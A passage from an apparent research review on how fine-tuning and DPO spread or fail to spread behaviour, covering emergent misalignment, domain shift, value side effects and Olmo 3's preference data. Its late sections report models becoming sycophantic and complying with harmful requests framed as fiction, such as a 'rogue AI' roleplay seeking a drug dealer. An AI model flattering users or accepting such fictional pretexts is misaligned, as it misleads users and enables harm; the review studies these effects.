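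The damage may be easier to undo than to confine. Askin and colleagues could usually reduce misalignment to almost nothing by training on good answers from any one of their twelve combinations, even if a different one had caused it. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), however, a handful of good examples at first seemed to repair a model permanently largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the model could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

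Fine-tuning is therefore most likely to have only local effects when the data include varied prompts on which the model should behave as before, or when a penalty discourages the model from changing its answers to such prompts. Without either, a change is likely to spread if the model can fit the examples by strengthening a trait it already has. Full fine-tuning on insecure code is the main exception so far, but the evidence for it comes from one family of models. After fine-tuning on medical advice, the best place to look for side effects is probably financial or legal advice, rather than other medical tasks.

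## Experiments where training and test data differ

Developers sometimes worry that a narrow fault will spread, but more often they worry that a behaviour taught on one set of examples won't appear elsewhere. Researchers have tested whether it does in four situations: when the prompts come from another kind of text, when a different writer supplied the training answers, when the questions concern topics absent from the training data, and when a further round of training follows. Most evidence on whether behaviour carries over from chat to tool use comes from laboratories' own reports, which a later section covers.

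### From Reddit posts to news articles

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) trained models to summarise informal Reddit posts and tested them on formal news articles. The models were the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B with LoRA adapters. The training data consisted of about 92,000 Reddit preference pairs and 287,000 news articles with human-written summaries. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, compared each generated summary with a human one. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons that the generated summary won.

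The study covers SFT and five preference methods: DPO, PPO, ORPO, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). KTO needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" on single answers. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. PPO and GRPO learn from answers the model writes during training, while the other methods learn from a fixed dataset.

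The researchers also varied where the data came from. In the source-only condition, both SFT and preference training used Reddit. In two others, SFT used news alone or news and Reddit together, and preference training still used the Reddit pairs. In the last, called pseudo-labelling, the much larger Llama 3.3 70B wrote new summaries of the news articles. Preference training used these as the chosen answers and the original human summaries as the rejected ones. The table gives Llama's win rates. Before any training, they were 45.0% on Reddit and 16.0% on news.

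| Method | Reddit, source only | News, source only | News, after SFT on news | News, after SFT on both | News, pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 59.6% | 36.1% | 54.9% | 57.3% | 83.4% |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 56.8% | 68.5% | 78.5% |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 56.4% | 55.4% | 83.0% |
| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 57.1% | 57.0% | 82.4% |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | 60.1% | 58.1% | 61.4% |
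| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 63.1% | 60.7% | 80.2% |

In Karouzos and colleagues' experiments, DPO and GRPO had almost the same win rates on news after training on Reddit, at 58.1% and 58.8%. DPO's win rate fell by 32 points from Reddit to news and GRPO's by only 4, because DPO did much better on Reddit. The paper concludes from these falls that methods such as DPO transfer badly. But DPO, PPO and GRPO each raised the news win rate by 22 to 24 points over SFT on Reddit alone, without seeing any news. ORPO is the only method in the paper's table for which training on Reddit pairs did not help on news.

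The high scores for pseudo-labelling must have come from the student learning to summarise like a stronger model, in a way that the judge preferred to human summaries, more than from the news prompts. Llama trained by SFT on the larger model's news summaries won 95.7% of comparisons on Reddit posts, which it had not trained on, while SFT on Reddit's own summaries gave 59.6%. Measuring the value of the news prompts separately would have required the same larger model's summaries of Reddit posts. A tenth of the pseudo-labelled data worked about as well as all of it, which also fits the idea that the student was mostly learning a general style.

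That manner was very uniform. The researchers had each model write 16 summaries of each of 500 news articles and measured how much the summaries differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means no difference.

| Method | Source only | After SFT on both | Pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| DPO | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| KTO | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| ORPO | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
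| PPO | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| GRPO | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The fixed-data methods showed a clear trade-off between news score and diversity, and the models with the highest news scores wrote nearly the same summary every time. GRPO largely avoided this trade-off, scoring 80.2% on news with a diversity of 0.25. The paper's broader claim that reinforcement learning preserves diversity doesn't hold for PPO, which had the lowest diversity of all in the source-only condition. The paper's results for PPO with pseudo-labels are also doubtful, because the text gives a Reddit win rate of 31.87% and the table gives 71.87%. Low diversity isn't always a fault in this task, since good summaries of the same article should resemble each other.

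Olmo's results differed enough that the ranking of methods shouldn't be treated as general. After SFT on Reddit, DPO on Reddit left its win rates almost unchanged, at about 41% on both Reddit and news text. After SFT on news, DPO on the same Reddit pairs raised its win rate to 91.0% on Reddit and 60.4% on news. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

In a second test, the models learned from a Reddit forum for engineers and then answered questions from a forum for cooks. The change of domain hardly affected win rates. After DPO, Llama won 60.7% of comparisons on engineering questions and 61.5% on cooking questions. But its manner of answering also carried over. When asked why recipes put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey, the model explained that they soak up fat, keep the bird from sticking and burning, and prevent smoke and oven fires. The researchers describe this as an engineering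 persona and note that the judge often rates such answers as helpful. A win rate can therefore stay constant while a trained habit spreads to a subject where users didn't ask for it, so a test of values would have to measure the habit directly.

### Learning a ranking without a new habit

Training on a pair of answers that a model would never have written can teach it which is better without changing what it writes. Suppose a model talks like a pirate in one of every 100 million ordinary answers, and DPO raises the log-odds of pirate over plain answers by 10 nats. With β at 0.1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.31. Every pair now counts as correctly ranked, because the usual accuracy measure only requires the chosen answer to have become more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference model. But the model would still talk like a pirate in only about one of every 4,500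 answers. If it had started at one in 10,000, the same shift would have produced pirate talk 69% of the time. The effect can be weaker than this if another model wrote the rejected answers, because training then doesn't necessarily make the model's own plain answers less likely.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) makes the theoretical point that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward. Experiments in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) support this. Models trained on fixed data were better at telling good answers from bad than models trained on answers they generated during training, but they wrote worse answers.

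The pirate example comes from a 2026 forum discussion where two participants described small, informal experiments. One participant had Llama 8B write pirate-style and normal answers, then trained Qwen3-30B with DPO, through a LoRA adapter, to prefer the pirate ones. Qwen3-30B generally kept talking normally. The participant tried longer training, a higher learning rate and a variant of DPO, but lowering β worked best. The model then spoke like a pirate some of the time, but its output also broke down on ordinary instructions and mathematics. One would expect this if the model had to change a great deal before the style became visible.

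The other participant saw the same failure, then added a sentence to every training and test prompt asking the model to play a fictional character. With that addition, the larger Qwen3-235B answered like a pirate on about 60% of new prompts. Asking for a character presumably made pirate talk much more likely from the start, so a moderate shift was enough to bring it out. But the model was also different, so we can't tell from this result how much each change contributed.

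The participants were looking for an alternative to SFT on another model's answers. Such training does make a model write like its teacher, but the post under discussion, *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, reports that it often makes the model substantially less capable. The post tentatively suggests that SFT forces the model into an unfamiliar style of reasoning that it uses badly. A little further training, on data unrelated to the tests, restored the original style and most of the performance. The model had therefore kept the ability it seemed to have lost, much as it can keep an old habit after DPO changes how it ranks answers.

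### Six ways to supply the pairs

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, made a more systematic comparison while testing a new training method. They fully fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, both of which had already been through SFT. Some runs used the dataset's own pairs. In others, the model wrote six answers to each prompt before training, and a reward model either picked the best and worst or ranked two randomly selected ones. The researchers ran each version with and without a preliminary round of SFT on the dataset's chosen answers.

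They call the self-written answers "off-policy" because the model changes after writing them. Without prior SFT, though, these answers are on-policy at the start of training. If there is SFT, the model writes them after it. The table shows the average reward, multiplied by 1,000, of the models' answers to new prompts from the same dataset.

| Training | Llama, Magpie-Air | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
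|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 151.9 | 159.8 | 129.3 | 134.9 |
| SFT on chosen answers only | 164.9 | 163.3 | 121.9 | 125.8 |
| DPO, dataset's pairs | 190.3 | 178.3 | 145.2 | 138.1 |
| DPO, own best and worst | 176.1 | 182.0 | 149.1 | 148.4 |
| DPO, own random pair | 180.4 | 181.0 | 148.5 | 145.8 |
| SFT, then DPO, dataset's pairs | 194.3 | 190.1 | 144.3 | 141.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, own best and worst | 190.4 | 189.1 | 145.2 | 148.0 |
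| SFT, then DPO, own random pair | 190.7 | 188.3 | 143.6 | 145.4 |

(For Llama on Magpie-Air with SFT and the dataset's pairs, the paper prints two different test rewards. The table uses the one from its main results, which fits the validation score better.)

The best approach differed between the two datasets. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a stronger model than either student, wrote the answers in Magpie-Air. SFT on the chosen answers helped, and so did every form of DPO that followed. UltraFeedback's answers come from a mix of models, and the researchers judge them considerably worse than what the students could already write. SFT on the chosen answers lowered the reward, and DPO worked best on pairs the students had written themselves.

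Developers often recommend SFT on the chosen answers before DPO to bring the model closer to the preference pairs. If that were the main benefit, SFT should help most with the dataset's own pairs, which the model didn't write. This was true for Mistral on Magpie-Air, where SFT added 11.8 points with the dataset's pairs and about 7 with self-written pairs. In Llama, SFT added only 4.0 points with the dataset's pairs and 10 to 14 with self-written ones. A simpler explanation for Llama's result is that SFT improved the model's own answers, which gave DPO better pairs to learn from.

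Each DPO figure in the table is the best result from nine combinations of learning rate and β, and the researchers did not repeat the training runs, so differences of a point or two mean little. The training and test prompts came from the same dataset, so the comparison tests the effect of who wrote the answers, not of unfamiliar questions. It measures quality, and a more capable writer's answers are not necessarily better examples of a value.

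In the same study, SFT on correct solutions slightly lowered the share of tests that Llama's programs passed on LeetCode exercises, from 20.9% to 18.8%. DPO on pairs of the model's own programs then raised it to 30.2%. This is a counterexample to an older finding, reported in the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), that DPO fails to improve models on difficult tasks such as writing code.

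### Opinions the data never mention

Annotators' preferences reflect their habits and background even when the conversation is mundane. If DPO transmitted more than the preferences themselves, a model trained on British annotators' choices about everyday chat might move towards British views on religion or climate policy. Two researchers at Stanford looked for this effect in another small, informal study.

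They took conversations from PRISM, which also supplied the questions for *Value Drifts*, but kept only those in which people had not been told to discuss values or controversial subjects. This gave roughly 600 preference pairs each for the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. They trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B on each country's pairs, using DPO with β at 0.1 and a rank-16 adapter. They then asked the models up to 2,556 questions from international opinion surveys and compared the probabilities the models gave to the answer options with how people in each country had responded. A similarity of 1 would mean a perfect match.

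All four models were more similar to American and British opinion (about 0.74) than to Chilean or Mexican opinion (0.70 to 0.72). Each model's "own-country advantage" is its similarity to its own country minus its average similarity to the other three.

| Training country | Own-country advantage |
|---|---|
| United States | +0.022 |
| United Kingdom | +0.021 |
| Chile | −0.033 |
| Mexico | −0.016 |

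None of these differs reliably from zero. The measure is also poor, because any model that leans towards American and British opinion will show a positive number for those two countries and a negative one for the others, whatever its training data. Comparing different models on the same country is more informative. On Chilean opinion, the British model came closer than the Chilean one by 0.0024, which is a tiny difference and in the wrong direction.

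The researchers compared 150 texts from the American model with 140 from the British one on 22 features of style and found three small differences. The American model used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British model used more question marks. All three effects were below 0.3 standard deviations, and with 22 features, about one would appear significant by chance. A classifier given all 22 features identified the training country correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

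This study found no evidence that opinions leaked through neutral conversations, but it could only have detected a strong effect. The model is one of the smallest in general use, and each training run lasted only about 110 updates. The value gap in everyday conversations is also probably close to zero, so a null result is unsurprising. A larger dataset with a consistent hidden difference between the chosen and rejected answers could produce a different result.

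### When another round of training follows

Developers rarely stop after one preference dataset. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective and then on a second, to see how this affected the first. They used rank-32 LoRA adapters with β at 0.3, and the second stage used the model produced by the first as its reference. They tested four pairs of objectives, each in both orders, with about 1,900 to 9,000 preference pairs per objective.

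The researchers measured these results on fixed pairs of answers that they had kept out of training. The margin is β times how much the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected answers has grown since the original model. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs whose gap has grown at all, so an untrained model scores 50%.

| Dataset | First objective, then second | Margin on the first, before and after second stage | Accuracy on the first, before and after second stage |
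|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 0.93, 0.71 | 67.0%, 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 0.73, 0.23 | 66.1%, 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, coherence | 4.05, 3.78 | 86.1%, 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, verbosity | 0.93, 0.72 | 66.0%, 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 14.07, 16.93 | 95.6%, 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 0.62, 1.23 | 67.3%, 57.4% |
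| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following, honesty | 8.20, 15.11 | 85.1%, 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, instruction-following | 5.33, 13.11 | 82.4%, 84.1% |

Performance on earlier preferences fell in some cases, held steady in one and improved in others. In HH-RLHF, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict from the start. Training on harmlessness alone lowered accuracy on helpfulness to 38.1%, below the original model's level, and training on helpfulness first had much the same effect on harmlessness. After training on harmlessness and then helpfulness, the model was still more accurate on harmlessness (61.4%) than on helpfulness (57.8%), even though helpfulness came last. Accuracy on both objectives was also higher with this order than with the reverse.

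PKU-SafeRLHF also covers harmlessness and helpfulness, and the training settings were the same, but its harmlessness preference survived the second stage of training. Many of its pairs contrast a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer, and the first stage produced a margin about fifteen times as large as in HH-RLHF. The helpfulness preference held up less well when harmlessness training followed it, as accuracy fell by ten points even though the average margin doubled. The margin must have risen a lot on some pairs while more pairs than before fell below the original model's level, so the average alone would not have shown the decline.

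The overlap between instruction-following and honesty helps explain the improvement in UltraFeedback. Accuracy on honesty was already 84.3% after training on instruction-following alone. The two objectives are largely the same preference, so the second stage amounts to more training on it. UltraFeedback also had 875 updates per stage, compared with about 281 for HH-RLHF and 60 to 70 for HelpSteer2, so the amount of training may account for part of the difference between datasets.

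Bhandari and colleagues then asked whether forgetting occurs because the second objective directly opposes the first. During the second stage, the cosine between the two objectives' gradients was always close to zero, between −0.007 and +0.028, which they take as suggestive evidence against direct opposition. But the cosine was just as close to zero in UltraFeedback, where each objective plainly helped the other. If the cosine doesn't reveal such strong agreement, it probably wouldn't reveal conflict either. Gradients from small batches depend heavily on the individual examples, which could hide both.

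Their second test has a similar weakness. They found that the second stage moved the adapter at right angles to where the first had left it. But an adapter's A matrix starts out as random numbers, and with the usual initialisation an adapter of this shape has a length of about 48.9 before any training. After the first stage, all eight adapters had lengths between 48.8 and 49.4, so the test mostly compared the second stage's movement with the random starting numbers. It therefore gives little information about what the first stage had taught, and the cause of the forgetting is still unknown.

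The models in this study also did not generate any text. A preference that fades on fixed pairs may not disappear from a model's own answers, for the same reason that a preference learned on fixed pairs may not appear in them.

### Remedies and the gaps they address

Fresh on-policy pairs, whose answers come from the current model, reduce the gap between the training answers and the model's own. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* found that fixed data worked better when its answers were close to what the starting model would write. Using only fresh pairs takes a lot of work, because a person or a reward model has to judge new answers throughout training. Pan and colleagues describe a common compromise, which is to generate one batch from the model before training and mix it with existing pairs.

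Another compromise is to train in rounds, with new answers and a new reference model each time. Matrenok and colleagues show what this does to the ideal result. Each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r/β), so after N rounds:

```
π_N(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( N · r(x, y) / β )
```

Ideally, a single round with β divided by N would also produce this result, so ten rounds at 0.1 would give the same model as one round at 0.01. Multiple rounds help by keeping the data close to the model's current answers, whereas a single round at a low β has to move the model far from its data. In the researchers' own method, very low values of β led to fast improvement and then a sharp decline.

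Some of the benefit credited to fresh answers may come from the model that judges them. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) found in controlled experiments that a key reason training in rounds beats ordinary DPO is the separate preference model that scores the new answers. Zhang's alternative trains such a model first, then uses its estimated probabilities in place of all-or-nothing labels. A developer can do this with a fixed set of answers, so part of the benefit doesn't require new ones.

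Training on more varied prompts addresses the gap in subject and style. In the summarisation study, adding news to the SFT data raised Llama's news win rate from 36.1% to 57.3% for SFT alone and from 58.1% to 68.5% for DPO, although the preference pairs still came only from Reddit. DPO lost two points on Reddit. KTO gained less on news and lost far more on Reddit, where its win rate fell from 81.1% to 60.9%. PPO gained nothing on news. Varying the SFT data therefore seems to help DPO on new kinds of prompts with little loss on the original ones, at least when developers know roughly which prompts to expect.

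Running SFT before DPO can also address the answer gap, by moving the model's answers towards those in the pairs. When Karouzos and colleagues skipped SFT and ran DPO directly on the base Llama model, it did nearly as well on Reddit as with SFT (85.2% against 89.9%) but far worse on news (38.3% against 58.1%). The choice of SFT data also matters. After SFT on news, DPO on Reddit pairs barely improved the model's Reddit summaries. Adding a round of SFT on Reddit between the two raised the win rate from 67.8% to 91.9% on Reddit and from 56.8% to 65.6% on news.

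SFT can move the model too far. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, in *RL's Razor*, found that the amount a model forgets depends on its KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers tends towards solutions with a small divergence, while SFT can end up arbitrarily far away. According to *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, a smaller learning rate can reduce forgetting considerably with little loss on the new task, though not in every case. The UltraFeedback results show that SFT on answers worse than the model's own can make the model worse before DPO starts.

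None of these remedies was designed to protect an earlier preference from later training. The obvious thing to try is mixing some of the first objective's preference pairs into the second stage, since mixing harmless examples into narrow fine-tuning often limited its side effects. Bhandari and colleagues did not test this, because they trained each stage on only one objective.

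## Unintended value changes in experiments and in an open model

Ordinary preference data can change values that nobody meant to change. Pairs that reward empathy may also teach a model to flatter, and pairs that reward vivid fiction may teach it to write things it used to refuse. To study these side effects, some researchers train a model on one value and measure how its other values change. Other researchers start from Olmo 3, whose data and checkpoints are public, and look for the training stage and the preference pairs that changed its values.

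### Fifteen values, one at a time

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, tried to teach 15 values to eight open models from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mistral Nemo families. They defined a value as any trait that shows in a model's text, from empathy and honesty to deception and violence. They pooled four public preference datasets, including UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and had a Mistral model list the values in each answer. For each target value, they kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed it, and swapped the labels where necessary to make that answer the preferred one. The number of pairs ranged from 637 for violence to 66,509 for empathy. They then trained a separate rank-4 adapter for each value, using DPO with β = 0.1.

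To test whether the models had adopted a value, the researchers gave them 6,360 writing requests on political issues and counted the answers that expressed it. They also tried a system prompt asking for the value, with and without the training. The table gives simple averages over the models of each type.

| Starting models | Neither | Prompt only | DPO only | DPO and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
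| Base (3 models) | 1.6% | 1.6% | 8.2% | 24.1% |
| After SFT (2 models) | 2.9% | 29.7% | 4.1% | 34.6% |
| Fully post-trained (3 models) | 2.8% | 37.6% | 4.2% | 42.2% |

In models that had already been post-trained, DPO alone added little more than one percentage point. Other models had written the answers in these preference pairs, so the trained models may have learned to rank the answers without much change in how they write.

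The amount of data did not predict success well. Justice had 3,590 pairs and appeared in about half of the answers after DPO and prompting, while engagement had 8,899 pairs and appeared in 2%. Justice is a natural theme for an essay on a political issue, which probably helped. Lowering β from 0.9 to 0.01 raised the share of answers in which fairness appeared from 39% to 82%, as theory predicts.

Training a model on one value usually strengthened related ones too, such as innovation with creativity, transparency with honesty, and fairness with justice. Some of these pairs are near-synonyms, so their appearing together isn't much of a side effect. On a benchmark of 500 harmful requests, models taught empathy, honesty or legality refused more often than the originals, and models taught deception or violence refused less often. Training on creativity lowered refusals more than training on deception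 or violence did, although few developers would consider creativity dangerous.

All 15 values also made the models more empathetic and validating on a test of human-like behaviour. Arora and colleagues conclude that the models became more sycophantic, but they did not test this directly, for example by checking whether the models agreed with false claims or abandoned correct answers. Their test counts an answer as validating if it affirms the user's opinions, feelings or experiences as legitimate. A model can do that without being sycophantic, such as when it comforts someone after a bereavement. Arora and colleagues cite earlier work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training for warmth increased sycophancy and factual errors. In the study by Arora and colleagues, scores on school mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed.

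A bigger problem is that the published comparisons of refusals and human-like behaviour compare models that had both DPO and the prompt with models that had neither. The prompt was mostly responsible for producing the target value in post-trained models, so it may have caused most of the side effects too. The study is good evidence that asking for one value changes others, but it doesn't show how much of that change DPO causes by itself.

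### The Value Alignment Tax

One simple measure of side effects is the average change in each non-target value divided by the change in the target value. If security is the target and training raises it by 0.10 while lowering stimulation by 0.04, the ratio for stimulation is −0.4. Chen and Shen (2026) define this ratio in *Value Alignment Tax* but argue that it misses whether values move together from one situation to the next, which their main measure is meant to capture.

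They had a language model write 264 everyday scenes set in 12 countries, then actions that express or suppress 56 narrow values, which belong to Schwartz's ten basic ones. The model under test rates these actions before and after training. For each sample s and basic value v, the shift δ_s(v) is the later score minus the earlier one. The tax is then:

```
R(v, w) = Spearman correlation of δ_s(v) and δ_s(w) over the samples
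VAT(v)  = √( Σ_w R(v, w)² )
nVAT    = √( Σ_v Σ_w R(v, w)² / number of values )
```

A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are in the same order. VAT(v) is large when changes in v tend to accompany changes in other values, and nVAT summarises this for the whole set of values. The measure counts any joint movement as a drawback, even when honesty and kindness increase together.

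Chen and Shen trained Qwen3-4B with SFT and DPO, using rank-32 adapters, and averaged the results over the checkpoints of each run. "Gain" is the change in the target value, with positive numbers meaning success. (The printed formula would make successful suppression negative, so they presumably reversed the sign for it.)

| Goal | SFT gain | SFT nVAT | DPO gain | DPO nVAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
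| Suppress power | −0.011 | 0.118 | 0.093 | 0.135 |
| Suppress hedonism | 0.069 | 0.122 | 0.091 | 0.121 |
| Suppress stimulation | 0.253 | 0.110 | 0.081 | 0.111 |
| Reinforce security | −0.118 | 0.101 | −0.148 | 0.121 |

Neither SFT nor DPO performed better overall, and both weakened security as a value when they were meant to strengthen it. According to the paper's text, SFT produced higher gains with a modest tax. This is true for stimulation but not for power, the value discussed in that passage.

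The tax may be mostly noise. Every value correlates perfectly with itself, so nVAT as defined can't be lower than 1, and the reported figures make sense only if Chen and Shen left those self-correlations out. With ten values, nVAT is then three times the typical correlation between two different values, so a tax of 0.12 means a correlation of about 0.04. Two unrelated series of 600 samples would often correlate that strongly by chance, and Chen and Shen report no baseline from shuffled data. When they steered four models with example decisions in the prompt rather than by training, gains ranged from −0.18 to 0.83 but nVAT stayed between 0.09 and 0.15, which is probably too narrow a range for a measure of side effects.

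One of the paper's examples is more convincing than its totals. In a scenario set at a crowded health fair, the original model offered to guide families to the right services and mind their children. After steering to suppress power, it left them to manage by themselves. The steering had suppressed helpfulness along with any tendency to take charge.

### A matrix of side effects

*may research note* (May 2026) used a more direct measure. It took nine prohibitions from AI companies' published rules, such as telling no white lies, using no stereotypes and not affirming a user's delusions. For each one, a language model generated situations in which following the rule conflicts with another value, such as the user's autonomy. The model to be trained then wrote one answer that followed the rule and one that ignored it, and DPO trained it to prefer the first.

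Each of the nine trained models then faced new conflicts for all nine rules. The entry for training on rule i and testing on rule j is:

```
entry = (after − before) / (1 − before)
```

"Before" is the share of conflicts in which the original model follows rule j, and "after" is the same share for the model trained on rule i. If training against white lies raises the avoidance of stereotypes from 40% to 70%, the entry is 0.5, because the 30-point rise is half of the 60-point gap to perfect compliance. Losses count for more when the starting rate is high, so a fall from 90% to 70% gives −2.

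The main question in the note is whether the side effects can be predicted. These are the 72 off-diagonal entries, where the training and test rules differ. When the researchers repeated the experiment on Olmo-2-7B-SFT with different splits of the data, the entries had a rank correlation of about 0.8, so the side effects were mostly repeatable. Training another model gave a correlation of about 0.63, which the researchers treat as a realistic ceiling for prediction. Side effects in Qwen2.5-7B and a larger Olmo model also correlated significantly with those in Olmo-2-7B-SFT.

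The note's own predictor needs no DPO. It gives each rule a vector, which is the average difference between the model's activations when a prompt tells the model to follow the rule and when a prompt tells it to do the opposite. The more similar two rules' vectors are, the more training on one should affect the other. These similarities correlated with the matrix at about 0.32, which is higher than the correlation from comparing the rules' descriptions with a text-embedding model but only half the realistic ceiling. Similarity is the same in both directions, so this method can't predict that training on honesty helps fairness more than the reverse. The matrix's 72 entries also come from only nine rules, so they amount to fewer than 72 independent tests.

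### Olmo's values from stage to stage

These experiments isolate values that a developer would normally train together. Sun and colleagues instead followed Olmo-3-7B-Instruct through its actual post-training. Their test, described in the longer write-up *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, has 43,960 queries that each involve an implicit choice between two of 265 values. A judge model rated how strongly Olmo's answer favoured each value, and the value with the higher rating won the comparison. The researchers used these results to calculate a score for every value with a Bradley–Terry model, the model of comparisons that DPO also assumes.

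Scores for safety-related values, such as age-appropriateness and sensitivity to trauma, rose during SFT, whose data included examples written for safety. They fell during DPO, while scores for values such as luxury and sexual freedom rose. The last stage, reinforcement learning, changed the scores much less. The researchers suggest this is because it rewarded only answers that a program could check.

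A Bradley–Terry score is relative, so a value's score can fall because other values win more often. The scores therefore show that Olmo's priorities changed, but not how many of its answers changed or by how much.

### Predicting the DPO changes from the pairs

Sun and colleagues then tried to predict the changes during DPO without running it. They fed the chosen and rejected answer of each training pair to the SFT model and subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the chosen one. The result is a vector for what the pair rewards. They also computed a direction for each value from the test's example answers, which range from strongly opposed to strongly in favour. The dot product of the two vectors measures how far a pair pushes towards a value, and the prediction is its average over the dataset:

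```
prediction(v) = average over pairs of [ h(chosen) − h(rejected) ] · d_v
```

Here h is the activation vector for an answer and d_v is the direction for value v. Ranking the values by this number and comparing the ranking with the actual changes gave a Spearman correlation of 0.741. According to the write-up, 1% of a dataset gives similar predictions, so the data's effect on the values must be spread widely over the pairs.

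The method ranks values against each other but doesn't predict how much each will change. A positive average doesn't guarantee that the value will rise, because the direction may contain something that almost any dataset would reward, such as fluent text.

The researchers then found a simpler explanation for most of the change. DPO had made Olmo less likely to refuse. For some values, the example answers that most strongly favour the value are refusals. A model can show respect for intellectual property, for instance, by declining to copy a book. When Olmo refused less, its scores on all such values fell together. A method that detects only whether the pairs favour refusing or complying could therefore rank many of the 265 values correctly, and Sun and colleagues think theirs is probably doing this.

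They also built a second test from queries that rarely lead to refusals. On this test, changes in value scores were still related to the values' refusal rates on the first test, though less strongly. Olmo may therefore have become less cautious in its answers, as well as answering more often.

Two further experiments show that the average difference between chosen and rejected answers does not fully predict the effect of DPO. In pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones, but DPO on these pairs made Olmo less safe. The researchers' explanation is that even the chosen answers were much less safe than what Olmo would have written itself. In the other experiment, they trained Olmo on 16,000 of its own DPO pairs, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped. Training with the swapped labels made Olmo refuse more, and it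 changed Olmo's values more than training with the original labels did, although the pairs contained the same text.

### Goodfire's predictive data debugging

Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, developed a related method that looks for any behaviour, not just a list of values. It is building the method into its platform, Silico, so it has a commercial interest in the results. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical account.

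The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, each active on only some texts. One feature might respond to bold headings and another to apologies. Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Olmo 3's SFT data, then recorded which features were active in each chosen and rejected answer in Dolci, Olmo 3's preference dataset. They grouped features that tend to occur together, and grouped pairs of chosen and rejected answers with similar content. Within each group of pairs, they calculated how much more often each group of features appeared in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones, and subtracted the same figure for the rest of the dataset. The largest differences are the predicted effects of DPO.

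To check the predictions, they ran DPO and compared the features in the model's answers before and after. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation (R² = 0.9). For predictions about particular kinds of prompt, the figure was 58%, partly because each kind often makes up only about 0.1% of the data.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports the 0.9 for predicting changes in groups of internal features in one Llama model, on prompts from the same dataset that supplied the preference pairs. Its opening paragraphs present the figure more broadly, as a measure of how well the method predicts which behaviours DPO will strengthen or weaken. The features that change most across a whole dataset tend to concern formatting, tone and stock refusals, which are easier to predict than a rare but harmful habit. The 0.9 also doesn't show that the method is better than Sun and colleagues', whose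 0.741 is for predicting a different thing in a different model.

The company's main finding about Dolci, which it describes as about 260,000 pairs, is that models complied with more harmful requests after DPO. This happened in Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Llama 3.1 8B, and also in a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on the older Tulu 3 preference data. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, including ones that only sound dangerous. This fits Sun and colleagues' explanation well, because a model that had become worse only at recognising danger would not be expected to refuse fewer harmless requests.

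Goodfire traced the regression to preference pairs in which the chosen answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Many of these requests used fiction as a pretext. One prompt sets up an imaginary world without ethics and asks the model, playing a rogue AI, to find a dealer who can supply a certain substance. The DPO model showed a similar weakness when a prompt asked it to imagine writing a thriller and describe a character with an illegally modified pistol. It tried to help, while the SFT model refused.

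The method also found effects that nobody would have tested for. In one group of preference pairs, the preferred answer was fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, and the rejected answer was a polite refusal. Another group taught the model to praise users who asked grand but meaningless questions about physics. Sycophancy barely changed on general tests during DPO, because the SFT model was already highly sycophantic. An average score can therefore hide a new habit that appears on only one subject.

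The problems were easier to find than to remove. For harmful requests, the most reliable remedy was changing the reward during training so that complying earned less, which raised refusals and kept much of DPO's improvement in general ability. For four narrower problems, including the physics flattery, the best remedy reduced the behaviour on average, but only the drop in invented web links was statistically reliable. Filtering out the fan-fiction pairs didn't stop DPO from strengthening that habit, and the researchers note that the SFT data contained a much larger set of similar stories.

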